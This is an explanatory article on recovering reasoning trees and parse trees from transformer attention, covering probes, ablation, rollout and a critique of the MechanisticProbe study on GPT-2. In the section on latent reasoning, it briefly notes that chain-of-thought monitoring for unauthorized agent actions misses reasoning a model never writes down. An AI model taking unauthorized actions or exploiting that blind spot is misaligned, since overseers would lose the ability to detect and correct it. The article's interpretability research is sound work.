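# Recovering reasoning trees from transformer attention, and testing them against the correct procedure

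## Attention maps, reasoning trees and probes

To study how a language model answers a question that takes several steps, interpretability researchers can record its attention, which is how strongly it linked each word to the words before it. From those numbers they try to rebuild a diagram of the steps, called a reasoning tree. If the tree matches the steps that solve the problem, the model may have worked through them. It may also have used a shortcut that gives the right answer on most inputs without carrying out the steps. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether models carry out the steps or use a shortcut, and built a tool to find out.

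### One input through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The version usually used to generate text, the decoder-only transformer, predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from the tokens before it.

Take the input "Paris is in", and suppose that each word is one token. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, so the example has three streams side by side. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, made up of several heads, and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the stream:

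$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention block adds and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "France" a high probability. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To produce another token, the model appends the one it has just chosen to the input and runs another forward pass.

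The feed-forward block processes each position on its own, while attention heads read the streams at the current position and all earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). The feed-forward block can transform what the stream at "in" already holds, but it cannot read the stream at "Paris". So if a model combines a fact at the start of a prompt with a rule further on, at least one attention head must have moved information between positions. This is the best reason to look for traces of reasoning in attention.

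### Computing one row of an attention map

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It does so by multiplying the stream by three matrices whose entries the model learned in training. A file search is a fair analogy, with the query as the search term, the keys as labels on the files and the values as their contents. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

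$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad a_{i,j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The exponentials and the division make up the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The zeros for later positions come from the causal mask: Vaswani and colleagues set those scores to minus infinity before applying the softmax. They divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely moves.

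Suppose $d = 4$ and the query at "in" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Let the keys be (2, 1, 0, 1) at "Paris", (0, 1, 0, 2) at "is" and (1, 0, 0, 1) at "in".

1. The dot products of the query with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2.
2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 2, 0 and 1.
3. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, with a sum of 11.11.
4. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

These three numbers form the bottom row of the attention map. With a query of (0, 2, 0, 0) at "is", the whole map looks like this:

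| From ↓ / to → | Paris | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| in | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The head then mixes the value vectors in these proportions, passes the mixture through one more learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at "in". A large weight may still carry little information, because a weight of 0.67 on "Paris" adds very little to the stream if the value vector there is close to zero.

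Every head in every layer produces its own attention map. Hou and colleagues point out that the language model LLaMA produces millions of attention weights for an input of 100 tokens. Anyone who wants to read a tree from these weights has to discard or average most of them first.

### A reasoning tree

Consider four statements and a question:

1. Mia is in the garden.
2. It is raining in the garden.
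3. Anyone who is out in the rain gets wet.
4. Tom owns a bicycle.

Does Mia get wet?

Statements 1, 2 and 4 are facts and statement 3 is a rule. The bicycle has nothing to do with the question, which leaves two useful facts and the rule. One way to the answer looks like this:

```
height 2               Mia gets wet
                      /            \
height 1   Mia is out in the rain   \
              /          \           \
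height 0  statement 1  statement 2  statement 3
```

The tree has five nodes and four edges, and each edge joins a premise to the conclusion that follows from it. The leaves are the statements the reasoner starts from, and they have height 0. The intermediate conclusion has height 1 because one step of inference lies beneath it. The answer is the root, at height 2. Statement 4 is not part of the tree. If a conclusion were used in two later steps, the diagram would be a reasoning graph rather than a tree.

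Somebody else could combine statements 2 and 3 first, conclude that anyone in the garden gets wet, and only then bring in Mia. That tree would have the same leaves and root but a different intermediate step. So even in a problem this small, the experimenter partly chooses which procedure counts as correct. Conventions for drawing the tree also vary. Hou and colleagues place the input statements themselves at the nodes, so a rule can sit at height 1 in their trees.

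They also split recovering a tree into two smaller tasks. The first is to tell the useful statements from the useless ones, which here means separating the statement about the bicycle from the rest. The second is to assign each useful statement its height in the tree.

### Steps inside the model and steps in writing

Language models can also reason in writing. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) uses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model that writes a chain of thought first states that the performer is John Lennon, and then that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. It can attend to the written intermediate conclusion in later forward passes. A model that has to answer at once has one forward pass to find the first token of the answer, so any step through Lennon has to happen in the residual stream.

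The number of layers limits how many such steps a model can do without writing them out. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on questions with two, three and four steps ("hops") and found that the number of layers required grew linearly with the number of hops. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure of this limit, the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. A longer computation has to go through the written chain of thought.

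Models can now do a good deal of reasoning without writing it out. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5, answering without a chain of thought, gets half of the questions right that take people about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the figure for this later model is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs through some of its layers repeatedly instead of passing through each layer once. Companies monitor written reasoning as one way to check that AI agents are not taking unauthorized actions, according to the same article, but this monitoring misses any steps that a model doesn't write down.

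### Why right answers do not settle the question

A model could answer "yes" about Mia because the prompt contains a rule about getting wet and no word like "not" or "never". On a test set where the answer to most such questions is "yes", it would score well without connecting Mia to the rain. A model could also answer the question about "Imagine" by linking the song directly to Yoko Ono, since their names appear together in many texts.

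Careful test design removes some of these routes. The dataset in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in the training data. On the remaining questions, the best models combined their facts successfully 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, and 5% of the time when it was a year. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, noticed that a question about the 17th US president looks like two hops but may need only one, because the phrase so commonly introduces Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him. After excluding such cases as far as possible, Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro still answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly.

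Accuracy can even fall in the pattern that step-by-step reasoning would predict. One question in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* follows a river from Einstein's birth city to a capital, then goes to the capital's airport and finally to a chemical element. Astra got it right 20% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62% when the prompt named the city (Ulm), 70% when it named the river, and 100% when it named the capital. Each hop removed made the question easier, which is hard to explain if Astra had memorised the answer. But the post acknowledges that Astra may answer some of its questions without going through every step internally. Test scores can rule out some explanations but usually leave several, and choosing among them requires examining the model's internals.

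### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal quantities while the model itself stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a function from an intermediate output of the model to a property of interest, and includes attention weights among these outputs. In the garden example, the input could be the last token's attention to each statement, and the property whether the statement is useful.

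Hou and colleagues chose a very simple probe, the k-nearest-neighbours classifier. It finds the labelled examples whose attention weights are most similar to those of a new case and gives the new case their most common label. Simplicity matters because a powerful probe might learn to solve the reasoning task by itself, and we would then learn little about the model from its success.

Researchers often grade a probe by its F1 score. Precision is the share of the probe's positive verdicts that are right, recall is the share of true positives that it finds, and

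$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a probe labels all four garden statements "useful". Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score for the useful class is 0.86. It never identifies the bicycle statement as useless, so its F1 score for that class is 0. Macro F1, the average over the two classes, is 0.43, so it penalizes a probe that gives every statement the same label.

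A probe's score also needs a baseline. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a surprising amount even from networks with random weights, so a high score may not reflect anything the model learned. Hou and colleagues therefore rescale their results so that a probe on an untrained model scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check in 2019, called the control task. They assigned labels at random and retrained the probe, which could then do well only by memorising them.

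None of this shows that the model uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data in which every example had the same value of some property, so tracking it would not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations.

### Ablation and patching

Interventions address that gap by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on the answer. Ablation removes a component, such as a head. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, distinguish replacing the component's output with zeros from replacing it with an average over many inputs. Zeros are cruder because they can put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and accuracy may drop for that reason alone. Ablation can also make an important head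 look dispensable, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

Patching is more precise. It uses a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as one in which Mia is in the kitchen and stays dry. The researcher runs the model on the garden prompt and stores the output of one head, then runs it on the kitchen prompt and measures how strongly it prefers "no". The researcher then runs the kitchen prompt again, replacing that head's output with the stored one. If the preference shifts towards "yes", the stored output carried information about Mia's situation that affects the answer.

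### Three claims of increasing strength

Studies that recover a tree from a model can support three different claims, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

- The tree is decodable. A probe can predict well above the baseline which statements belong to the tree and at what height.
- The model uses the tree. When a researcher ablates or patches the quantities that encode it, the answers change in the way the tree predicts.
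- The model carries out the procedure. It derives the intermediate conclusions from their premises and derives the answer from those conclusions.

Evidence that a model uses the right statements doesn't show that it follows the correct procedure. A model's heads could pick out statements 1 to 3 and ignore the one about the bicycle, while the later layers only check the selected statements for a negation and answer "yes" if they find none. A probe would separate the useful statements from the useless one, and ablating the heads would hurt accuracy because negations in irrelevant statements would now interfere. Yet the model would never have represented the conclusion that Mia is out in the rain.

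To rule such a model out, a researcher has to find the intermediate conclusion and intervene on it. Overwriting "out in the rain" with "indoors" should change the answer to "no" even though the prompt stays the same. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) applies the converse test, causal scrubbing, to a small transformer. This test replaces an internal quantity with its value from a different input on which, under the hypothesis, it should mean the same thing. In the garden example, the replacement could come from a prompt in which Mia is out in the rain on a beach. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should stay the same.

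## Parse trees: the first structures read from attention

Researchers looked for sentence structure in attention before they looked for reasoning trees. Linguists had already annotated thousands of sentences with trees, so researchers could easily check a recovered tree against the correct one. Most of the methods date from 2018 to 2020.

The usual target was a dependency tree, in which every word except the root has one parent, the word it depends on. In "Mia eats red apples", the root is "eats". "Mia" depends on "eats" as its subject, "apples" depends on it as its object, and "red" depends on "apples". The standard measure, the attachment score, is the percentage of words assigned the right parent. An undirected version ignores which end of a link is the parent.

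Many of these studies used BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words instead of continuing a text. BERT has no causal mask, so each word can attend to words before and after it.

### From one attention map to a tree

Take an invented attention map for the four words:

| From ↓ / to → | Mia | eats | red | apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| eats | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
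| red | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| apples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The simplest method picks as each word's parent the other word it links to most strongly. This gives "Mia" and "red" the right parents. But it also makes "red" the parent of "apples", so each of those two words is the other's parent and the links don't form a tree. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) applied this method to each of BERT's 144 heads in *What Does BERT Look At?*

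A maximum spanning tree avoids such loops. It is the tree with the largest total weight that connects all the words. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, computed one for every head they examined, taking the root from the correct tree. With "eats" as the root, their algorithm works like this:

1. Every other word takes its strongest link, which produces the loop between "red" and "apples".
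2. The algorithm compares ways to break the loop. Linking "apples" to "eats" (0.3) instead of "red" (0.5) costs 0.2. Linking "red" to anything other than "apples" costs 0.5.
3. It makes the cheaper change. The tree now has a total weight of 1.5, and it is the correct one.

Some heads link words to their parents, and others link parents to their dependents. To cover both cases, *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each weight by the weight in the opposite direction before computing the tree. In the example, the pair "red" and "apples" would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

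Clark and colleagues also trained a probe to combine all the heads. It estimates the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ as

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k \big(w_k\, a^k_{i,j} + u_k\, a^k_{j,i}\big)\Big)$$

where $a^k_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ in head $k$. Training sets only the numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$, two for each head.

Suppose the map above belongs to head 1, and that in head 2 "apples" gives 0.8 to "eats", 0.1 to "red" and 0.05 to "Mia". Suppose also that training gives $u_1 = 2$, $u_2 = 4$ and zero for both $w$'s. Then "eats" scores 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.8 as the parent of "apples", "red" scores 1.4 and "Mia" scores 0.4. The probabilities are 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03, so adding head 2 corrects the mistake from head 1. A second version of the probe also uses word vectors, so it can rely on different heads for different pairs of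 words.

### How much of the tree the heads recovered

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) tried both the strongest link and the spanning tree on a larger BERT with 384 heads. In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) chose up to four heads for each grammatical relation, averaged those heads' attention maps and computed a spanning tree from the average.

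The table gives scores for whole English sentences. The studies used different test sentences and scoring rules, so the meaningful comparison is between each score and the baseline in the same row.

| Study | Method | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raganato and Tiedemann | best single head, spanning tree | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Clark and colleagues | best single head, strongest link | 34.5 | 26.3 |
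| Ravishankar and colleagues | best single head, spanning tree, undirected | 47 | 36 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | up to four heads per relation, spanning tree | 52.0 | 35.5 |
| Clark and colleagues | trained combination, attention only | 61 | 26 |
| Clark and colleagues | trained combination with word vectors | 77 | 58 |

In every row but the last, the baseline links neighbouring words. It is hard to beat because many English words are next to their parents. The best head in the first row comes from translation models with 48 heads for each of seven target languages. It was chosen by its score on the test sentences, which inflates that score. Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that their higher-scoring trees mostly linked each word to the next one, much like the baseline. A supervised parser scored 88.2 on the same sentences.

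Single heads did much better on single relations. One BERT head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while a rule that always picks the word at the best fixed distance reached 40.0%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head was only 0.2 points ahead of such a rule. Htut and colleagues found a similar contrast, with 86.4% against 40.5% for objects but 84.0% against 78.7% for adjectives. In a BERT with random weights, the best heads reached only 13% and 11% on these two relations, so training had produced the links. Yet the full trees from single heads were not much better than the baseline. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has specialist heads for particular relations but no head that parses whole sentences.

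The higher scores further down the table come from combining specialist heads. The 77 in the last row should be compared with what word vectors achieve without attention, because they already carry a lot of information about grammar. A small network given only the word vectors and the distance between the words scored 58. The probe that scored 77 scored only 30 when its attention maps came from a BERT with mostly random weights. Much of the sentence's structure could therefore be decoded from BERT's attention, but only with a trained probe that drew on many heads.

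The results also varied by language. The method of Limisiewicz and colleagues scored below its baseline in Turkish (29.3 against 38.8) and Korean (28.8 against 49.3). Ravishankar and colleagues recovered trees from the heads of a multilingual BERT before and after training it to parse. The English score, measured on sentences used in the training, rose from 47 to 71, but the Chinese score fell from 42 to 38.

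### Rollout and flow

All of these methods analyze each layer separately. But by the upper layers, the stream at "eats" mixes information from several words, so attention to that position is no longer attention to "eats" alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace this information back to the input.

The first, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer to get one map $W_\ell$. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection that carries each stream forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers:

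$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each row of $R$ estimates how much every input word contributed to one final position.

Suppose two layers both have the map from the example. The residual term halves every weight and adds 0.5 to the diagonal. "Apples" can then reach the final position of "Mia" by four paths:

- through "Mia" in the middle: 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055
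- through "eats": 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090
- through "red": 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015
- through "apples": 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055

Rollout adds them up to 0.215. The largest part passes through the verb, a route that neither layer's map shows by itself.

The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest amount that can pass from one end to the other. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the path through "eats" carries 0.30 instead of 0.09. The four paths share no pipes here, so their capacities add up to a total flow of 0.55. In deeper networks, paths share pipes, so their capacities can't simply be added.

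Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a blank and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage nearly disappeared on a smaller version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, where the correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

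These numbers concern which words matter for a prediction. A tree must also show which word is attached to which, and rollout loses that information as layers accumulate. After twelve layers with the example map, each of the four rows of $R$ is within 0.01 of (0.12, 0.24, 0.27, 0.37) in every entry, so "Mia" and "red" appear to draw on the sentence in the same way. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, describe the general case using the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. When it is small, the rows are nearly identical. The coefficient shrank with depth in their trained models, but they point out that this convergence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything, since multiplying the matrices can produce it.

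### Why rollout fails in deep causal models

A causal mask makes the problem worse, because the common profile then concentrates on the first token. Abnar and Zuidema used models without a causal mask and warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in models with one. Hou and colleagues later proved a lower bound on the effect.

The first position can attend only to itself, so its stream contains nothing but the first token. Suppose that every attention weight the mask allows is at least $\epsilon$, and let $s_\ell$ be the first token's smallest share at any position after $\ell$ layers. In the next layer, each position takes at least $\epsilon$ directly from the first position. Whatever it takes from elsewhere already contains a share of at least $s_\ell$. Therefore

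$$1 - s_{\ell+1} \le (1-\epsilon)(1 - s_\ell), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad s_L \ge 1 - (1-\epsilon)^L$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 32 layers, the first token's share is at least 0.81 at every position. If every weight is at least 0.05, the input can have at most 20 tokens, since each row adds up to 1. But the argument only requires the weight on the first token to be at least 0.05 at every position, so the bound can also hold for longer inputs.

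This derivation leaves out the residual connection. Rollout's usual residual term halves the weight on the first token, so $\epsilon$ becomes $\epsilon/2$ and the guaranteed share after 32 layers drops to 0.56. Reaching 0.81 would take about 65 layers. If the residual connection carried 90% of each stream instead of half, the guaranteed share after 32 layers would be only 0.15. The residual connection therefore slows the drift towards the first token but doesn't stop it, and the size of the effect depends on the share one assumes for the connection. In the map for "Paris is in" from the previous section, the last position gives 0.67 to "Paris". Three such layers raise that share to 0.95 without the residual term and to 0.70 with it.

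These shares come from rollout, a simplified calculation that omits the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, so they don't show that a 32-layer model loses the information in the rest of its prompt.

Rollout has also done poorly in practice on models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023) compares rollout on a decoder with its own method, which perturbs attention. On a question-answering dataset, rollout identified the relevant parts of the input with an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the perturbation method. On images, rollout wrongly highlighted the last two patches, possibly because of the causal mask. The bound does not predict that error, so the first token is probably not the only problem. Hou and colleagues gave up on accumulated attention and trained a nearest-neighbour probe on the last token's attention in each layer.

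### Artificial grammars and dynamic programming

Annotated English sentences are short and fairly easy to parse from local clues. For a harder test, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed their own context-free grammars in *Physics of Language Models*. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of other symbols until only tokens remain. Their main grammars have seven levels, and the hardest ones use only three distinct tokens in strings that can be hundreds of tokens long. The same few tokens can belong to many phrases, so a parser can't work out the structure piece by piece as it could with matching brackets. Because the researchers generated the strings themselves, they knew the correct parse of each one.

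The textbook way to parse such a string is dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems, stores the answers and combines them to solve larger ones. With the rules S → A B, A → 1 2 and B → 2 1, a parser given the string 1 2 2 1 first records that A can produce the first two tokens and B the last two. It then combines these records and finds that S can produce the whole string. If a transformer stores each record at the last token of its phrase, position 4 has to read from position 2 to combine them.

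Allen-Zhu and Li trained models the size of GPT-2 small on the strings alone, then looked for the stored records and the reads. To find the records, they trained linear probes to predict which symbols each token belongs to at every level of the parse. On the hardest grammar, the probes were 86% to 100% accurate depending on the level, compared with 45% to 71% for probes on an untrained model. When a phrase ended, the probes could predict its symbol from the model's state at the phrase's last token or an adjacent one.

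For the reads, they turned to attention. Most of it depended simply on the distance between tokens, so they subtracted the average weight for each distance:

$$B_{j \to i} = A_{j \to i} - \overline{A}_{j-i}$$

The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of phrases, especially from one phrase end to the nearest earlier one. In the small example, this is the link from position 4 to position 2.

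Looking for dynamic programming differs from looking for a static parse. A dependency tree describes a finished sentence and gives each word one parent. In dynamic programming, a link retrieves an intermediate result that exists only once its phrase is complete. A parser may also store results that fit locally but never become part of the final tree. Many orders of computation lead to the same tree, so we cannot infer from the tree which one a model used. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore looked for the stored results and the links between adjacent phrases, which every version of the algorithm needs.

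They found both, but they also trained models in which attention could not follow phrase boundaries. One had fixed attention that averaged over earlier tokens in windows of various lengths, regardless of what the tokens were. It still learned the grammars well and did better than the standard GPT-2 design, though the best models had flexible attention. On the hardest grammar, probes recovered the parse from this model with 93% to 100% accuracy. So a model can build up parse information without the attention pattern that resembles dynamic programming.

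## Finding the k-th smallest number: a tree recovered from GPT-2

Hou and colleagues call their nearest-neighbour probe MechanisticProbe. Before applying it to questions in English, they tried it on GPT-2 with a task that involves almost no language, finding the k-th smallest number in a list of 16. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8, continuing its training on about 980,000 random lists with the right answers. The prompt contains only the numbers, so each copy has to learn in training which k to look for. Each number is one token. In the released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), the numbers come from a pool of 512.

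Take a shorter list, 7, 2, 9, 4, 5, and let k = 2. The leaves of the tree are the two smallest numbers, and the root is the answer:

```
height 1          4
                /   \
height 0       2     4
```

This tree represents a two-stage procedure that finds the k smallest numbers, then picks the largest of them. The answer appears twice because it is both one of the k smallest numbers and the final result. For k = 1, the tree shrinks to a single number and the second stage isn't needed.

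### Reducing the attention data

For 16 tokens, GPT-2 produces 12 × 12 × 16² = 36,864 attention weights, including those that the causal mask sets to zero. Hou and colleagues reduce them in two steps:

1. They keep only the weights that the last token gives, because the model predicts the answer from the residual stream at that position. This leaves 12 × 12 × 16 = 2,304 weights.
2. They average the 12 heads in each layer, which leaves 192.

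Each number in the list now has 12 weights, one per layer. The averaging hides differences between heads. If one head gives a number 0.6 and the other eleven give it 0, the average is 0.05, the same as if all twelve gave it 0.05. Keeping only the last token also hides any comparisons the model makes at earlier positions.

Hou and colleagues checked whether the last token's attention is enough for k = 2, using lists with the smallest number at position 8 and the second smallest at position 12. Most positions attended to these two numbers in the lower layers and to the second smallest in the upper layers, much as the last token did. They conclude that the last token is enough. But the other positions that attend to these numbers may also contribute to the computation, and the probe leaves out their attention.

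### Two classifiers and two scores

In symbols, the split into selecting the useful statements and assigning their heights is

$$P(G \mid A) = P(V \mid A)\; P(G \mid V, A)$$

$A$ stands for the reduced attention weights, $V$ for the set of numbers in the tree and $G$ for the tree. The equation holds because a tree determines which numbers are in it. One classifier estimates $V$ by using each number's 12 weights to predict whether it is among the k smallest. The other is given only the correct k smallest numbers and predicts which of them is the answer, so mistakes in selecting the numbers cannot lower its score.

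Both classifiers use a vote of the 8 nearest neighbours, in which closer neighbours count for more. The labelled numbers come from 1,024 test lists. One part of the data supplies the neighbours and the other supplies the test cases, and then the two parts swap roles. The code splits the data very unevenly, and for selecting the k smallest numbers, the smaller part holds only 32 lists.

The probing score is the macro F1 score $F$, rescaled against the untrained model's score $F_0$:

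$$S = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

For k = 2, the classifier that selects the k smallest numbers has an F1 score of 96.77 on the fine-tuned model and 48.60 on the untrained one. The probing score is therefore (96.77 − 48.60) / (100 − 48.60) = 0.937, or 93.7 on a 100-point scale. Below, "selection score" means this probing score, and "height score" means the one for finding the answer among the k smallest numbers.

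The raw F1 for the height score can never drop below 50%. The code labels the answer as both a leaf and the root, and every number given to this classifier is a leaf, so the F1 for "leaf" is always 1. If $f$ is the F1 for "root", the average is $(1+f)/2$. The constant leaf term cancels in the formula, which gives $(f - f_0)/(1 - f_0)$.

### The scores

| k | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Selection score, pretrained | Selection score, fine-tuned | Height score, pretrained | Height score, fine-tuned |
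|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 7.1 | 92.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 93.7 | 20.7 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 98.2 | 13.5 | 91.6 | 13.6 | 95.8 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 20.7 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 93.4 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 13.8 | 88.2 |
| 6 | 92.6 | 24.8 | 86.9 | 11.2 | 95.1 |
| 7 | 91.4 | 25.9 | 76.6 | below 1 | 91.6 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22.3 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 93.9 |

Two of the height scores don't match the raw F1 scores that Hou and colleagues also report. Based on the raw scores, the height scores should be about 1.4 for pretrained GPT-2 at k = 5 and about 94.9 for fine-tuned GPT-2 at k = 7. Neither correction changes the overall result.

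"Pretrained" is GPT-2 as OpenAI released it. It never gave the right answer, as expected, since the prompt contains no question. Yet its selection score rose to 26, so its attention already reflected the size of the numbers to some degree. Hou and colleagues noticed that it often gave the largest number slightly more attention in layer 11. If this model replaced the untrained one as the baseline, the fine-tuned selection score at k = 7 would be 68 instead of 77, so most of the selection information comes from fine-tuning.

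The result also held when they fine-tuned only part of the model for k = 2. Training only the attention blocks gave 99.3% accuracy, and training only the feed-forward blocks gave 94.1%. In both cases, the attention patterns and probing scores were close to those of the fully fine-tuned model.

### Early layers, late layers and longer lists

Hou and colleagues gave the probe the attention weights from layer 1 only, then from layers 1 and 2, and so on, to see where in the network the information appears. The selection score was high after the first few layers, then rose gradually. The height score stayed low until about layer 10. The average attention maps, with the numbers sorted by size, are consistent with these scores, since the last token attends to the k smallest numbers in the lower layers and to the k-th smallest in the top layers. Hou and colleagues interpret this as the model carrying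 out the tree's two stages in order.

They also tried lists of 64 numbers, with k from 1 to 32. As k increased, accuracy fell smoothly from nearly 100% to around 15%. The selection score stayed above 30 throughout, but the height score collapsed to 0 at around k = 20. They think the model still finds roughly the right set of numbers but fails to pick the answer from it.

The collapse may be due more to the probe than to GPT-2. At k = 20 the answer is one number in 20, so a vote among eight neighbours will rarely favour it, and the F1 for a label that the probe never assigns is 0. GPT-2 still did much better than chance in a range of k where the probe detected nothing. Picking a number from the list at random would be right less than 2% of the time.

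### Removing heads

To test whether GPT-2 uses the information that the probe finds, Hou and colleagues removed heads and measured accuracy. They sorted the heads by how narrowly each one focuses on numbers of a particular size. For each head, let $p_r$ be the average share of attention that the last token gives to the $r$-th smallest number. The size entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{r=1}^{16} p_r \log p_r$$

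A head's size entropy ranges from 0, when all its attention goes to one rank, to 1, when its attention is spread evenly over all ranks. A head that always splits its attention evenly between the two smallest numbers has a size entropy of 0.25. Position entropy uses places in the list instead of ranks. A head that always attends to the first number in the list has a position entropy of 0 but a size entropy of 1, because the first number in a random list can have any rank. Most heads in the fine-tuned models focused on either size or position.

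Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy, about 15 of the 144, greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy barely affected it. For k = 1, accuracy stayed high even after removing the 90% of heads with the lowest position entropy.

From this, Hou and colleagues infer a causal relationship between their probing scores and the model's performance, and conclude that GPT-2 reasons by following the tree. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because any procedure that solves the task must use the sizes of the numbers and can largely ignore their positions, which don't affect the answer. For example, a model that ranked all 16 numbers would also fail without its size heads.

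The choice of heads adds to the problem, because Hou and colleagues chose them by entropy rather than by their contribution to the probe. A head that always attends to the largest number therefore counts as a size head, although the largest number isn't in the tree. The code switches off a head at all 16 positions, but the probe reads only the last one. Hou and colleagues argue that removing size heads would lower the probing scores, but they report no probing scores for the pruned models. The code also includes a run that removes heads at random, which would be a useful comparison, but the published results omit it.

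### Untrained models and control tasks

The untrained GPT-2 is an easy baseline to beat. Its raw F1 for selecting the k smallest numbers is between 47 and 50 for every k. For k = 1 it is 48.38, almost exactly the score of a classifier that always predicts "not useful". Random weights contain no information about which number is larger, so subtracting this baseline corrects for little besides guessing.

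*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating such comparisons as hypothesis tests, with many randomised models instead of one. It also lists milder ways to randomise, such as resetting only some blocks or using a partly trained model. For the number task, a natural choice would be a GPT-2 fine-tuned for a different k. If a probe could pick out the 5 smallest numbers equally well from a model trained to find the third smallest, attention would be falling with size, and the model would not be selecting a set.

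Hou and colleagues call their untrained baseline a control task, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained model and randomise the labels instead. If a probe predicts parts of speech, for example, the control gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition.

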